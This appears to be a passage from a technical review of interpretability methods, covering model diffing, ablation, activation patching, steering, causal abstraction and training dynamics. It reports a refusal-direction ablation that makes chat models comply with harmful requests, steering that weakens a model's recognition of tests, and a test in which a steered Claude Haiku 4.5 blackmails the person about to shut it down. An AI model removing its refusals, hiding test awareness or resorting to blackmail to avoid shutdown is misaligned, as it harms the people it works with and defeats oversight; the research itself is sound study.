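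The rotation also worked between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took the "elephant" vector minus the "dog" vector from Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained only on text, and rotated it into Qwen3-VL 2B, which also takes images. When they added the result to Qwen3-VL's activations for a photograph of a dog, its answer was "elephant". Qwen3-VL was trained on paired images and text, but similar transfers worked with image classifiers trained without text.

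This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the borrowed vector changes the output as predicted. But it concerns common words and object classes, so it fits Koepke and colleagues' view that models share broad categories. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect a rotation. It proves that separately trained models learn the same representation up to a rotation if their data depict the same world and their training pairs relate the same states of it. Ordinary image and text data only partly meet these conditions.

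### Circuits and features across seeds and sizes

Two models can share broad categories and still process them differently, so researchers also have to compare circuits. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues tracked the circuits for several simple tasks, including indirect object identification, during the training of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The same general algorithm for a task tended to appear at every size and persist during training, although the attention heads that carried it out could change. A description of the algorithm, such as "the model rules out the repeated name", may therefore apply to another model, but a list of the 26 heads in one model's circuit almost certainly won't.

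Sparse autoencoders add another source of variation, because the features they find depend on the random seed used in training. In a 2025 study cited by Biderman and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the seed. For one autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared with different seeds. The other 70% may still be meaningful, since there may be several useful ways to divide the same activations into features. But one autoencoder's features are not a definitive list of what a model represents, and a feature missing from a second model's autoencoder may still be present in that model.

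### Finding what fine-tuning changed

A similarity score measures how much two models differ, but doesn't identify the differences. Developers often need to identify them after fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), because fine-tuning can introduce unwanted behaviour. Model diffing is the search for the features or circuits that changed.

The simplest approach is to run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. Because fine-tuning starts from the original weights, the two sets have the same number of dimensions and mostly comparable directions. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on the differences, or use one trained on the original model and look for features that became stronger after fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers used the second method, then intervened on the strengthened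 features to find those responsible for misaligned behaviour.

A feature can also look new just because the fine-tuning data contain new topics. To rule this out, Bricken and colleagues (2024) updated an autoencoder in stages, changing the model and the data separately before combining the two changes. A feature that appears only when the new model reads the new data probably comes from fine-tuning.

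A crosscoder learns one list of features for both models. For each input it calculates a single strength *z*ᵢ for feature *i*, but gives the feature a separate direction in each model, *d*ᵢ in the original and *d*′ᵢ in the fine-tuned one. Training minimises

‖*h* − Σᵢ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + ‖*h*′ − Σᵢ *z*ᵢ*d*′ᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ *z*ᵢ(‖*d*ᵢ‖ + ‖*d*′ᵢ‖)

where *h* and *h*′ are the two models' activations. If *d*ᵢ and *d*′ᵢ have similar lengths, the models share the feature. If *d*ᵢ is close to zero, the feature seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model. The two models can have vectors of different lengths, so crosscoders also work across architectures.

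In 2025 Dumas and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the original and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It found many features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. The researchers then checked whether each feature's strength could help explain the original model's activations, and for many of them it could.

They traced these false positives to the last term of the formula, which penalises long directions. When a concept matters less in the original model, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking *d*ᵢ to zero even though the concept is there. The crosscoder can also represent a shared concept with one feature for the chat model and different features for the original, which makes the chat feature look exclusive to that model. Dumas and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of data. This greatly reduced the problem and left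 features that were more specific to the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. Changing these features also affected the model's behaviour.

Barez and colleagues warn that false positives may remain. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing feature, and current methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. If a feature for confessing past mistakes appears only in the fine-tuned model, the original model may still have a direction that would make it confess, and the fine-tuned model may not use the feature that was found. To check either possibility, researchers have to change the activations and see how each model behaves.

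## Changing activations to test cause and effect

A probe can find a property in a model's activations even if the model never uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations that carry the property, keep the input and weights the same, and see whether the output changes. They can do this without knowing the circuit. For example, to test whether a model relies on a subject being plural, they need to know where the activations carry that fact and how to change it there, but not which attention heads put it there or read it.

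An intervention also puts the network into a state it would not have reached by itself, and this causes most kinds of error in these experiments.

### Ablation and self-repair

To ablate a component, such as an attention head, is to replace its output *h* with a value *h̃* that carries no information about the input. If *Y* is a measure of the model's behaviour, such as a logit difference, then

effect of the component = *Y*(with *h*) − *Y*(with *h̃*)

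The result depends on the choice of *h̃*. Zero ablation sets every entry to zero. If a head adds nearly the same vector on every input and later layers have adapted to it, zero ablation may break the model even though the head's output carries little information about the input. Mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small, substitutes the component's average output, so it keeps the constant part. But the average can also be unnatural. If an entry is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, its average is near 0, a value no sentence produces. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another, randomly chosen input. That value does occur in practice, though perhaps never together with the rest of the current activations. If different replacements have similar effects, the effect is less likely to come from one unnatural value.

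Ablation can also miss a component that matters if others take over its function, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues also found self-repair in factual recall, where a later layer often compensated after they ablated one attention layer of a language model. They called this the Hydra effect. It appeared even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't fully explain backup components.

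Self-repair shows up as a mismatch between a component's direct effect on the output and the effect of removing it. Suppose a head's output, passed straight to the unembedding matrix, adds 3.0 to the logit difference, but removing the head lowers the difference by only 0.5. Later components must have made up the other 2.5. To confirm this, the investigator repeats the ablation while holding the later components at their original values. If the difference now falls by 3.0, self-repair had hidden the effect. Without this check, an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the component.

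### Activation patching and causal mediation

Ablation removes everything a component contributes. Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces the activation with one from a second input that differs in a chosen way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the procedure with a question about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
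2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but give that component the stored activation.
3. Check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

If it does, the component carries information that the model can use to locate the landmark.

Causal mediation analysis, which comes from statistics, makes the size of this effect precise. A medical researcher might use it to ask how much of a drug's effect on heart attacks passes through blood pressure. In a network, the prompt takes the place of the drug and the component takes the place of blood pressure. Let *x* be the original prompt and *x*′ the changed one. *M*(*x*) is the component's activation on *x*, and *Y*(*x*, *m*) is the output on *x* when the investigator sets the component to *m*. Then

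total effect = *Y*(*x*′, *M*(*x*′)) − *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*))

direct effect = *Y*(*x*′, *M*(*x*)) − *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*))

indirect effect = *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*′)) − *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*))

The direct effect covers every route from prompt to output that avoids the component. The patch in step 2 measures the indirect effect, which covers the route through the component. In the invented results below, *x* is the Colosseum prompt and *x*′ is the Eiffel Tower prompt.

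| Prompt | Source of the component's activation | Logit of "Paris" minus logit of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Colosseum | Colosseum | −4.0 |
| Eiffel Tower | Eiffel Tower | +4.0 |
| Colosseum | Eiffel Tower | +1.0 |
| Eiffel Tower | Colosseum | +1.5 |

The total effect is 4.0 − (−4.0) = 8.0, the indirect effect is 1.0 − (−4.0) = 5.0, and the direct effect is 1.5 − (−4.0) = 5.5. The direct and indirect effects sum to 10.5, more than the 8.0 expected if the two routes were additive, because either route can supply much of the answer alone.

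Because of the overlap, patching in each direction suggests a different conclusion. Putting the Eiffel Tower activation into the Colosseum prompt produces 5.0 of the 8.0 points, or 63%, which makes the component look like the main source of the answer. Taking it out of the Eiffel Tower prompt loses only 4.0 − 1.5 = 2.5 points, or 31%, which makes it look minor. Both descriptions are right, because the component is nearly enough to produce the answer but the model mostly doesn't need it. A study that patches in only one direction will miss one of these two findings.

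### Patches that wake a dormant pathway

A component usually carries several pieces of information at once, so researchers also patch along a single direction *v* of length 1. If *h*_A and *h*_B are the component's activations on prompts A and B, the patched activation is

*h*_B + (*v*·*h*_A − *v*·*h*_B) *v*

This gives B's activation the same value along *v* as A's and leaves everything at right angles to *v* unchanged. When researchers don't know *v*, they can search for it automatically by adjusting *v* until the patch changes the output as they want. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a search can find a direction the model does not use.

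A two-number activation is enough to see how. Suppose that the first number differs between the prompts but nothing later in the network reads it. The second number could change the answer, but it is 0 on both prompts. Let *h*_A = (1, 0) and *h*_B = (−1, 0), and let *v* point halfway between the two axes, at (1/√2, 1/√2). The activations' values along *v* are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so the patched activation is

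(−1, 0) + √2 × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (0, 1)

The patch raises the second number from 0 to 1 and changes the answer, even though that number is 0 on both prompts. The prompts differ in the other number, which the rest of the model doesn't use. Replacing the whole activation with A's would have left the second number at 0 and the answer unchanged. It is therefore a warning sign when a patch along one direction works but replacing the whole component does not.

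MLP layers have many spare dimensions that make this possible. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations affect nothing later. In the indirect object task, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, even though that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They expect such directions in every MLP layer that lies between two components exchanging a feature. They find it implausible that so many layers really carry the feature twice, in two forms that normally cancel out, which would be an alternative explanation.

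The same effect may explain a puzzle about editing facts. Researchers can change what a model says about a landmark by slightly adjusting one weight matrix, and Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that this works even on matrices that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit. A successful edit may therefore have opened a new path to the output, so it doesn't show where the model stored the fact.

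Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed the search method, published a reply in 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covers explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept as correct. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The objection to the definition has some merit, since a direction that a network really uses may well have a part that later layers ignore. But a changed output is still not sufficient evidence that the network uses a direction. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that does encode the names' positions. They had more support for this one, because earlier circuit analysis had indicated where the information should be and further experiments confirmed the direction's role in the mechanism.

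### Amnesic probing

Patching requires pairs of prompts that differ in the property being studied, and these are hard to write for a property like part of speech. Researchers can instead erase the property from the activations. According to Barez and colleagues, probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) erased properties like these to test which ones BERT uses to predict words.

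They first trained a linear probe for the property. If the probe reads a direction *w*, one can remove it from every activation:

*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

Removing one probe's directions often leaves enough information for a new probe to detect the property, so the researchers kept training probes and removing their directions until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the cleaned activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

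Removing hundreds of directions could hurt the model whatever they contain, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives the results for BERT's final layer, whose activations have 768 entries. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. This accuracy is high because each word was visible in the input.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) | Word accuracy after erasure (%) |
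|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The two phrase properties illustrate why probing alone can't show that a model uses a property. A probe recovered them with about 85% accuracy, but erasing them very slightly improved word prediction. Erasing them at the final layer tests only what happens after that layer, so BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy didn't correlate significantly with importance for word prediction, although six is a small sample.

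The clearest evidence that BERT uses a property is for part of speech, sorted into 12 classes. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by fewer than five. Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important, but the evidence for this is weaker, because erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as it does in training, accuracy was 4.67% after either kind of removal, so that version of the test doesn't show whether BERT uses grammatical relations.

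Erasing a property may also remove others that tend to occur with it. To check for this, the researchers gave the erased labels back to the model as extra input and retrained the prediction layer. Accuracy rose to 97.3% when they restored the 12-class part of speech, so the loss of that property was enough to account for the damage. It reached only 73.8% when they restored grammatical relations, so that erasure had also removed something else. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. A model might still recover the property in a more complicated way, and the drop in its performance would then understate how much it uses the property.

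### Steering

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model is producing its output:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *v* is the steering vector and α sets its strength. Researchers usually compute *v* as a difference of means, as in the simplest kind of probe. They can also use the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature or a J-lens vector. If the texts with and without the property also differ in another way, such as length or tone, a difference of means will reflect that too.

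Researchers usually add the vector to the residual stream, at one or more layers, and at either every token or only chosen ones. The best layer is usually somewhere in the middle, and researchers have to find it by trial and error. At a very early layer, the model may not yet represent the property in this form, and at a very late layer, little computation is left for the vector to influence.

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues used steering to study why chat models refuse harmful requests. In 13 open models, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector made the models refuse harmless requests. Removing the activations' component along it, with the same projection that amnesic probing uses, made them comply with most harmful requests. The removal was needed to show that the models depended on this direction, because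 adding a vector shows only that a direction can produce a behaviour. Anthropic used steering in a similar way to weaken Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests.

Choosing the strength is harder than choosing the layer. α is hard to interpret by itself because activations differ in size between layers and models, so researchers often give the added vector's length as a fraction of the typical activation length. They try a range of strengths, including negative ones, and check that the effect changes steadily and that the model can still do other tasks. The table shows an invented example with a refusal vector and 20 random vectors of the same length.

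| Strength | Refusals with the refusal vector | Refusals with random vectors (average and range) | Accuracy on unrelated questions with the refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 11% (6–17%) | 79% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 45% (20–75%) | 41% |

At a strength of 0.1, the refusal vector has a large effect, the random vectors have almost none, and the model otherwise works normally. The larger effect at 0.3 is weaker evidence because random vectors also cause many refusals at this strength and accuracy on unrelated questions has halved, so much of the change may come from general disruption. Without the random vectors, an investigator might have reported the 92%. The investigator should also choose a strength using one set of prompts and measure the effect on another, since picking the row with the largest effect afterwards inflates the result.

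A random direction is a fairly lenient control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it is almost at right angles to most of the directions that later layers use, so adding it may have little effect on the model's output. A stricter control is to shuffle the labels before taking the difference of means, then rescale the result to the length of the original vector. This control vector comes from the same texts and lies among the directions in which the model's activations vary. Vectors for unrelated concepts are another good comparison.

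Even a well-described feature may not have the effect its description suggests. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) reports preliminary experiments at Anthropic on two features that were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to text about green and raised the logits of words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

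The features had different effects because they fed into different later features. The one that had seemed inactive connected to features for writing colours as codes in web pages. When the question was about the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Steering can therefore show no effect simply because the investigator chose the wrong prompt.

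Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to have the effect. A perfect ranking would score 0, and random rankings would average 0.5. The model scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions. Adding the later features improved its score to 0.355, which is still far from reliable.

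They also tried the method on features related to desperation. In a test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that the person about to shut it down is having an affair. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Strengthening one of the desperation features made it resort to blackmail, but strengthening any of the other candidates did not. The effective feature fed into features about acting on desperation, while the others fed into features about discussing it. One scenario isn't enough to show that this feature drives such behaviour in general. Still, comparing it with similar features gives better evidence than comparing it with random vectors, because it rules out the possibility that any push towards the topic of desperation is enough.

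### Causal abstraction

Steering and erasure test one property at a time. When an explanation has several steps, causal abstraction offers a formal way to test whether the network goes through them. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares a neural network to the weather or an economy, where huge numbers of small variables interact and a useful explanation has to refer to a few larger ones. The theory sets out when a simple causal model of this kind is true of the network, and is meant to guard against plausible explanations unrelated to what happens inside it.

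A network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, could first calculate *S* = *a* + *b* and then *S* + *c*, or first calculate *T* = *b* + *c* and then *a* + *T*. Both methods give the right sum, so no behavioural experiment on ordinary inputs can show which one the network uses.

To test the first hypothesis, the investigator picks a place in the network that might hold *S*, such as a few directions at one layer. They then run the network on a base input, but replace the activation there with the one from a second input, the source. This is activation patching with a causal model that predicts the exact output. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 7). If the place holds *S*, its value is now 4 + 5 = 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. The output would be 1 + 12 = 13 if the place held *T*, 16 (the source's own sum) if it held everything about the input, and still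 6 if it held nothing relevant.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the answer that the causal model predicts:

IIA = (number of swaps on which network and causal model agree) / (number of swaps)

Here are four swaps with invented outputs:

| Base | Source | Prediction if the place holds *a* + *b* | Prediction if it holds *b* + *c* | Network's output after the swap |
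|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 7) | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| (2, 2, 5) | (0, 3, 1) | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| (6, 1, 0) | (2, 7, 4) | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| (3, 3, 3) | (1, 0, 8) | 4 | 11 | 9 |

The first hypothesis has an IIA of 3/4, and the second has an IIA of zero. The swap in the last row had no effect, since the output is the base input's ordinary sum. The investigator could check whether the network handles repeated numbers differently. The investigator also has to choose inputs for which the two hypotheses predict different outputs. If the source in the first row had been (4, 5, 6), both would have predicted 12.

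In a real network, researchers don't know in advance which directions hold *S*, so distributed alignment search, the method behind the dispute over dormant pathways, learns them. It keeps the network's weights fixed and trains a rotation of the activations, so that swapping the first few rotated coordinates makes the network behave as the causal model predicts. The rotation is one kind of alignment map, which translates between the network's activations and the causal model's variables.

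### When any algorithm fits any network

The definition of causal abstraction allows alignment maps other than rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The proof relies on other mild assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. At every layer, different inputs must produce different activations, and every output must be reachable from some activation. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

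The reason is roughly that, if every input has its own activation, an unrestricted map can identify the input from its activation and assign the values the algorithm would have had for that input. After a swap, the map can translate the new values into some activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. Because the map itself then carries out the algorithm, a perfect score gives no information about the network. In the example above, both *a* + *b* and *b* + *c* could reach an IIA of 100%.

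Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect object task, using an algorithm that checks whether the two names appear in the same order the second time. With a flexible map, itself a neural network, the algorithm perfectly fitted models with random weights, which could not do the task. They also studied a smaller network trained to compare pairs of inputs. With rotations, the intermediate results seemed easy to find in the first layer and much harder to find in the third. With a flexible map, this difference disappeared.

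In the comparison task, flexible maps failed on an algorithm that keeps a full copy of the first input. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with every map tested. Further experiments suggested that the activations did contain the copy but the map was too small to extract it. A perfect map exists according to the theorem, but training isn't guaranteed to find it.

Flexible probes raise the same problem, because they can learn the task themselves. Researchers had hoped that intervening on the network would avoid the difficulty, and Sutter and colleagues show that it does not do so by itself. The evidence becomes informative again when investigators restrict the map or add a comparison that an overly powerful map would fail:

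- *Allow only simple maps.* In the 410-million-parameter model, the score with a rotation rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas a large flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start.
- *Run the same search on a network with random weights.* If the algorithm fits that network equally well, the map is doing the work.
- *Test on inputs that share nothing with the training set.* When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map's score fell sharply.

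The last of these may be the most useful, because it does not depend on a theory of how networks store information. The first, restricting the map to rotations, assumes that the network represents the variables along straight directions, and there is growing evidence that some concepts are not stored that way. A rotation would miss them, and the investigator would wrongly reject a correct algorithm. Rotations can also be too powerful. In some of the experiments, they scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the answer. Sutter and colleagues lean towards trusting rotations but say that they can't formally justify this, and recommend deciding case by case.

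If a simple map gives a high IIA on new inputs, and a random network gives a low one, that is good evidence that the network computes something like the algorithm's intermediate steps. Another algorithm could still predict the same results for every swap tried, which is one form of the wider problem of identifiability. Investigators can reduce that risk by writing down the rival algorithms first and choosing swaps for which they predict different results, as with *a* + *b* and *b* + *c*.

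<!-- Note to the editor, not part of the section: (1) The emotion concepts study (S5) is left out. The researcher's tool refused the paper as "not to be used" and said not to look for it at another address, and the page supplied is another address. That part of the remit is unfilled until someone clears the source. (2) S6 is the May 2026 update by Goel, Kauvar and Turner, so it carries their names instead of "Ayonrinde and Lindsey". (3) The details on McGrath et al. (2023), the 2024 reply by Wu, Geiger et al. and Arditi et al. (2024) come from general knowledge, not from supplied pages, and need checking. -->

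## Explaining how training produced a property

To learn why training produced a property, researchers can track the property across copies of the model saved during training, or try to trace it to particular training examples. Interventions on the finished model don't show why training produced it, and the origin of the backup heads in GPT-2 small is still unknown.

Studying how a network developed during training can also change how researchers interpret it. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to only one class of image, so they seemed like natural units for an explanation. Biderman and colleagues recount that these neurons turned out to harm performance, and that a later study explained the harm by finding that they were left over from an early stage of training.

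### Checkpoints and repeated runs

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one moment in its training. Pythia, a public collection from 2023, contains 16 language models with 154 checkpoints each. All of them processed their training data in the same order, so researchers can look up which data a model was trained on between two checkpoints. The shared order also means that a difference between models of two sizes doesn't come from the order of the data.

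In *LensLapse*, Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) applied the logit lens to 38 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. For one prompt, "The capital of Japan is the city of", "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at training step 8,000, but it was not the top prediction for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000. Its probability fell to 3.0% at step 32,000 and was 8.2% at the end. It was the top prediction at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints, so a study with few checkpoints could easily have misjudged when, or whether, the model learned the fact. These results come from a handful of prompts, but they are a reason not to assume that a model keeps what it has learned.

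Scores can also make gradual learning look sudden. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that this effect explains the sudden abilities other researchers had reported. Barez and colleagues conclude that it explains only some of them, since abrupt changes also appear in measures that give partial credit. A smooth average can also hide sudden changes. In 2026 Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped examples by how the model's loss on them changed during training. They found groups that the model learned abruptly when nothing unusual happened to the overall loss.

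A single training run may not be typical. In 2025 van der Wal and colleagues compared Pythia runs with different random seeds and found that abilities mostly emerged at similar stages, though a few runs differed substantially. Researchers can also fork a run by starting several continuations from one checkpoint and changing a single factor, such as the order of the remaining data. In 2020 Frankle and colleagues found that continuations from very early checkpoints could end in quite different solutions. Early training had largely settled the outcome for continuations from later checkpoints, which ended in solutions so closely related that the loss did not rise along a straight line from one set of weights to the other.

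### The sudden formation of induction heads

Induction heads, which also form part of the indirect object circuit, are the best-studied case of a mechanism forming during training. An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, the head attends to the token that followed the first "Mrs" and raises the probability that the model predicts that token next. The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the position after it, so that the induction head can find positions that follow a "Mrs".

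Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the ability to predict better as more text becomes available, with a simple score:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

Early in training, the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats easier to predict than the 50th (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The gap widened to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. In the same window, induction heads formed and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. Single-layer models, which can't form these heads, showed none of these changes.

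Predictions for individual words changed as induction heads would change them. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at finishing the word "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier in the text. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

These events coincide in many models, but something else could have caused all of them. For example, the models may have learned at that point to combine heads across layers in general, which would help induction heads and other mechanisms alike. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query with a vector at each position called the key. In the altered models, the key at position *j* became a mixture with the key before it:

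new key*ⱼ* = *s* · key*ⱼ* + (1 − *s*) · key*ⱼ*₋₁

Each head learned its own value of *s*, a number between 0 and 1, during training. A single head could now do what otherwise takes two. One-layer models developed the in-context learning they otherwise lack, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

This is much better evidence than the coincidence in time, because the researchers changed when one event happened and the timing of the other changed with it. It shows that induction heads are enough for a large improvement, but it doesn't show that they account for all in-context learning in a big model. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They had no such tests for their largest models, for which they had only about 15 checkpoints each.

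In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to choose between two labels given in the prompt. At first the models picked one of the two at random, then their accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99%. Blocking the direct route from first-layer heads to the output mattered earlier in training but made almost no difference by the end, so which heads the model used depended on the checkpoint. The individual heads developed gradually and their combined effect produced the jump, which shows that behaviour can change suddenly without a sudden change in any one component.

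*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a transformer so simple that 19 numbers can summarise its training. Three of them grew large, and together they make up an induction head. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the head emerged slightly sooner, so the other 16 were not necessary. In ordinary language models, the function of induction heads may change. Yin and Steinhardt reported in 2025 that some turn into heads that carry a description of the task, and that these come to matter most when a model learns from a few examples in its prompt.

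### Progress measures for grokking

A sudden change in a network's behaviour is more useful to researchers if they can predict it from the network's internals. The clearest example is grokking, in which a network quickly learns its training examples but starts to answer new ones correctly only after much more training.

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. In a version that wraps at 113, 55 + 71 is 13. They found that the finished network had turned each number *a* into an angle ω*a*, where ω is 2π*k*/113 for a few whole numbers *k*, called the key frequencies. Angles wrap around by themselves, and the network could add two of them with a school identity:

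cos(ω(*a* + *b*)) = cos(ω*a*) cos(ω*b*) − sin(ω*a*) sin(ω*b*)

It then favoured the answer *c* for which cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*)) was largest at the key frequencies, which is the right one.

Knowing this algorithm, the researchers could look for parts of it in earlier checkpoints. They calculated restricted loss after removing every frequency except the key ones, to measure how well the general algorithm would do by itself. They calculated excluded loss after removing only the key frequencies, to measure how well the network did from memorised answers, without the algorithm. Both measures changed steadily before the network's answers to new questions improved. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) summarises the training as memorisation, followed by circuit formation and then cleanup. The sudden improvement on new questions came during cleanup. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023),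 the general algorithm was present before then, but the memorised answers badly interfered with it.

In 2023, Varma and colleagues proposed that networks switch from memorising to generalising because the training procedure penalises large weights, and the general circuit achieves the same result with smaller weights than memorisation does. They used this explanation to predict behaviour that nobody had reported, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after more training on too little data. Their experiments confirmed these predictions.

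It isn't clear how far these findings apply to language models, which train on far more data and see most of it only about once. A progress measure of this kind also requires a full account of the finished mechanism, so researchers can't use it to predict a mechanism they haven't already analyzed.

### The local learning coefficient

Researchers can use the local learning coefficient without knowing in advance what they are looking for. It comes from singular learning theory, the mathematics of models in which many settings of the weights produce the same function. Neural networks are models of this kind, so the number of weights is a poor measure of how complex a learned solution is. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau et al., 2023) proposed measuring complexity from the shape of the loss around the solution instead.

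Suppose that training has reached weights *w*\*, where the loss is at a local minimum. Consider all nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε shrinks, the volume *V*(ε) of this region shrinks too, and up to a logarithmic factor

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* · ε^λ

for some constant *c*. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Four simple losses show what it measures:

| Loss near the minimum | Size of the region with loss below ε | λ |
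|---|---|---|
| *w*² | Length 2√ε | 1/2 |
| *w*⁴ | Length 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| *w*₁² + *w*₂² | Area πε | 1 |
| *w*₁², where *w*₂ has no effect | Area proportional to √ε | 1/2 |

A weight that has no effect adds nothing to the coefficient λ, and a flatter minimum has a lower λ. A solution with a low λ is simpler in the sense that fewer things about it have to be specified precisely.

The theory also predicts when a more complex solution should replace a simpler one. For Bayesian learning from *n* examples, the preferred solution is the one with the lowest value of approximately

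*n* · loss + λ log *n*

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.30 and a λ of 10, and solution B has a loss of 0.29 and a λ of 50. With 10,000 examples, A is preferred because it has the lower score (3,092, compared with 3,361 for B). With 100,000 examples, B is preferred, with a score of 29,576 compared with 30,115 for A. Bayesian learning can therefore proceed in stages, with more accurate but more complex solutions replacing simpler ones once there is enough data to justify the added complexity. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian learning, so for language models this is an analogy that needs testing.

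Nobody can calculate the volume for a real network, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. They start at *w*\*, repeatedly take a small step that lowers the loss, and add random noise and a pull back towards *w*\*. They then compare the average loss of the weights they visited with the loss at the start:

estimated λ = *n*β · (average loss nearby − loss at *w*\*), with β = 1/log *n*

Where the loss is flat, the noise moves the weights far without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low. For the losses *w*² and *w*⁴, the formula correctly gives 1/2 and 1/4. The strength of the pull has to be chosen carefully because, as *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains, the sampled region must be large enough to cover the minimum but small enough to exclude neighbouring ones. The definition also assumes the weights are at a minimum, which isn't true of most checkpoints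 the estimator is applied to.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland et al., 2024) estimates the local learning coefficient throughout the training of small language models. It divides training into stages at the points where the estimate changes direction or levels off. Many of these stages match changes in the model's internal structure and behaviour, even though the estimate uses only the loss, not a description of any mechanism.

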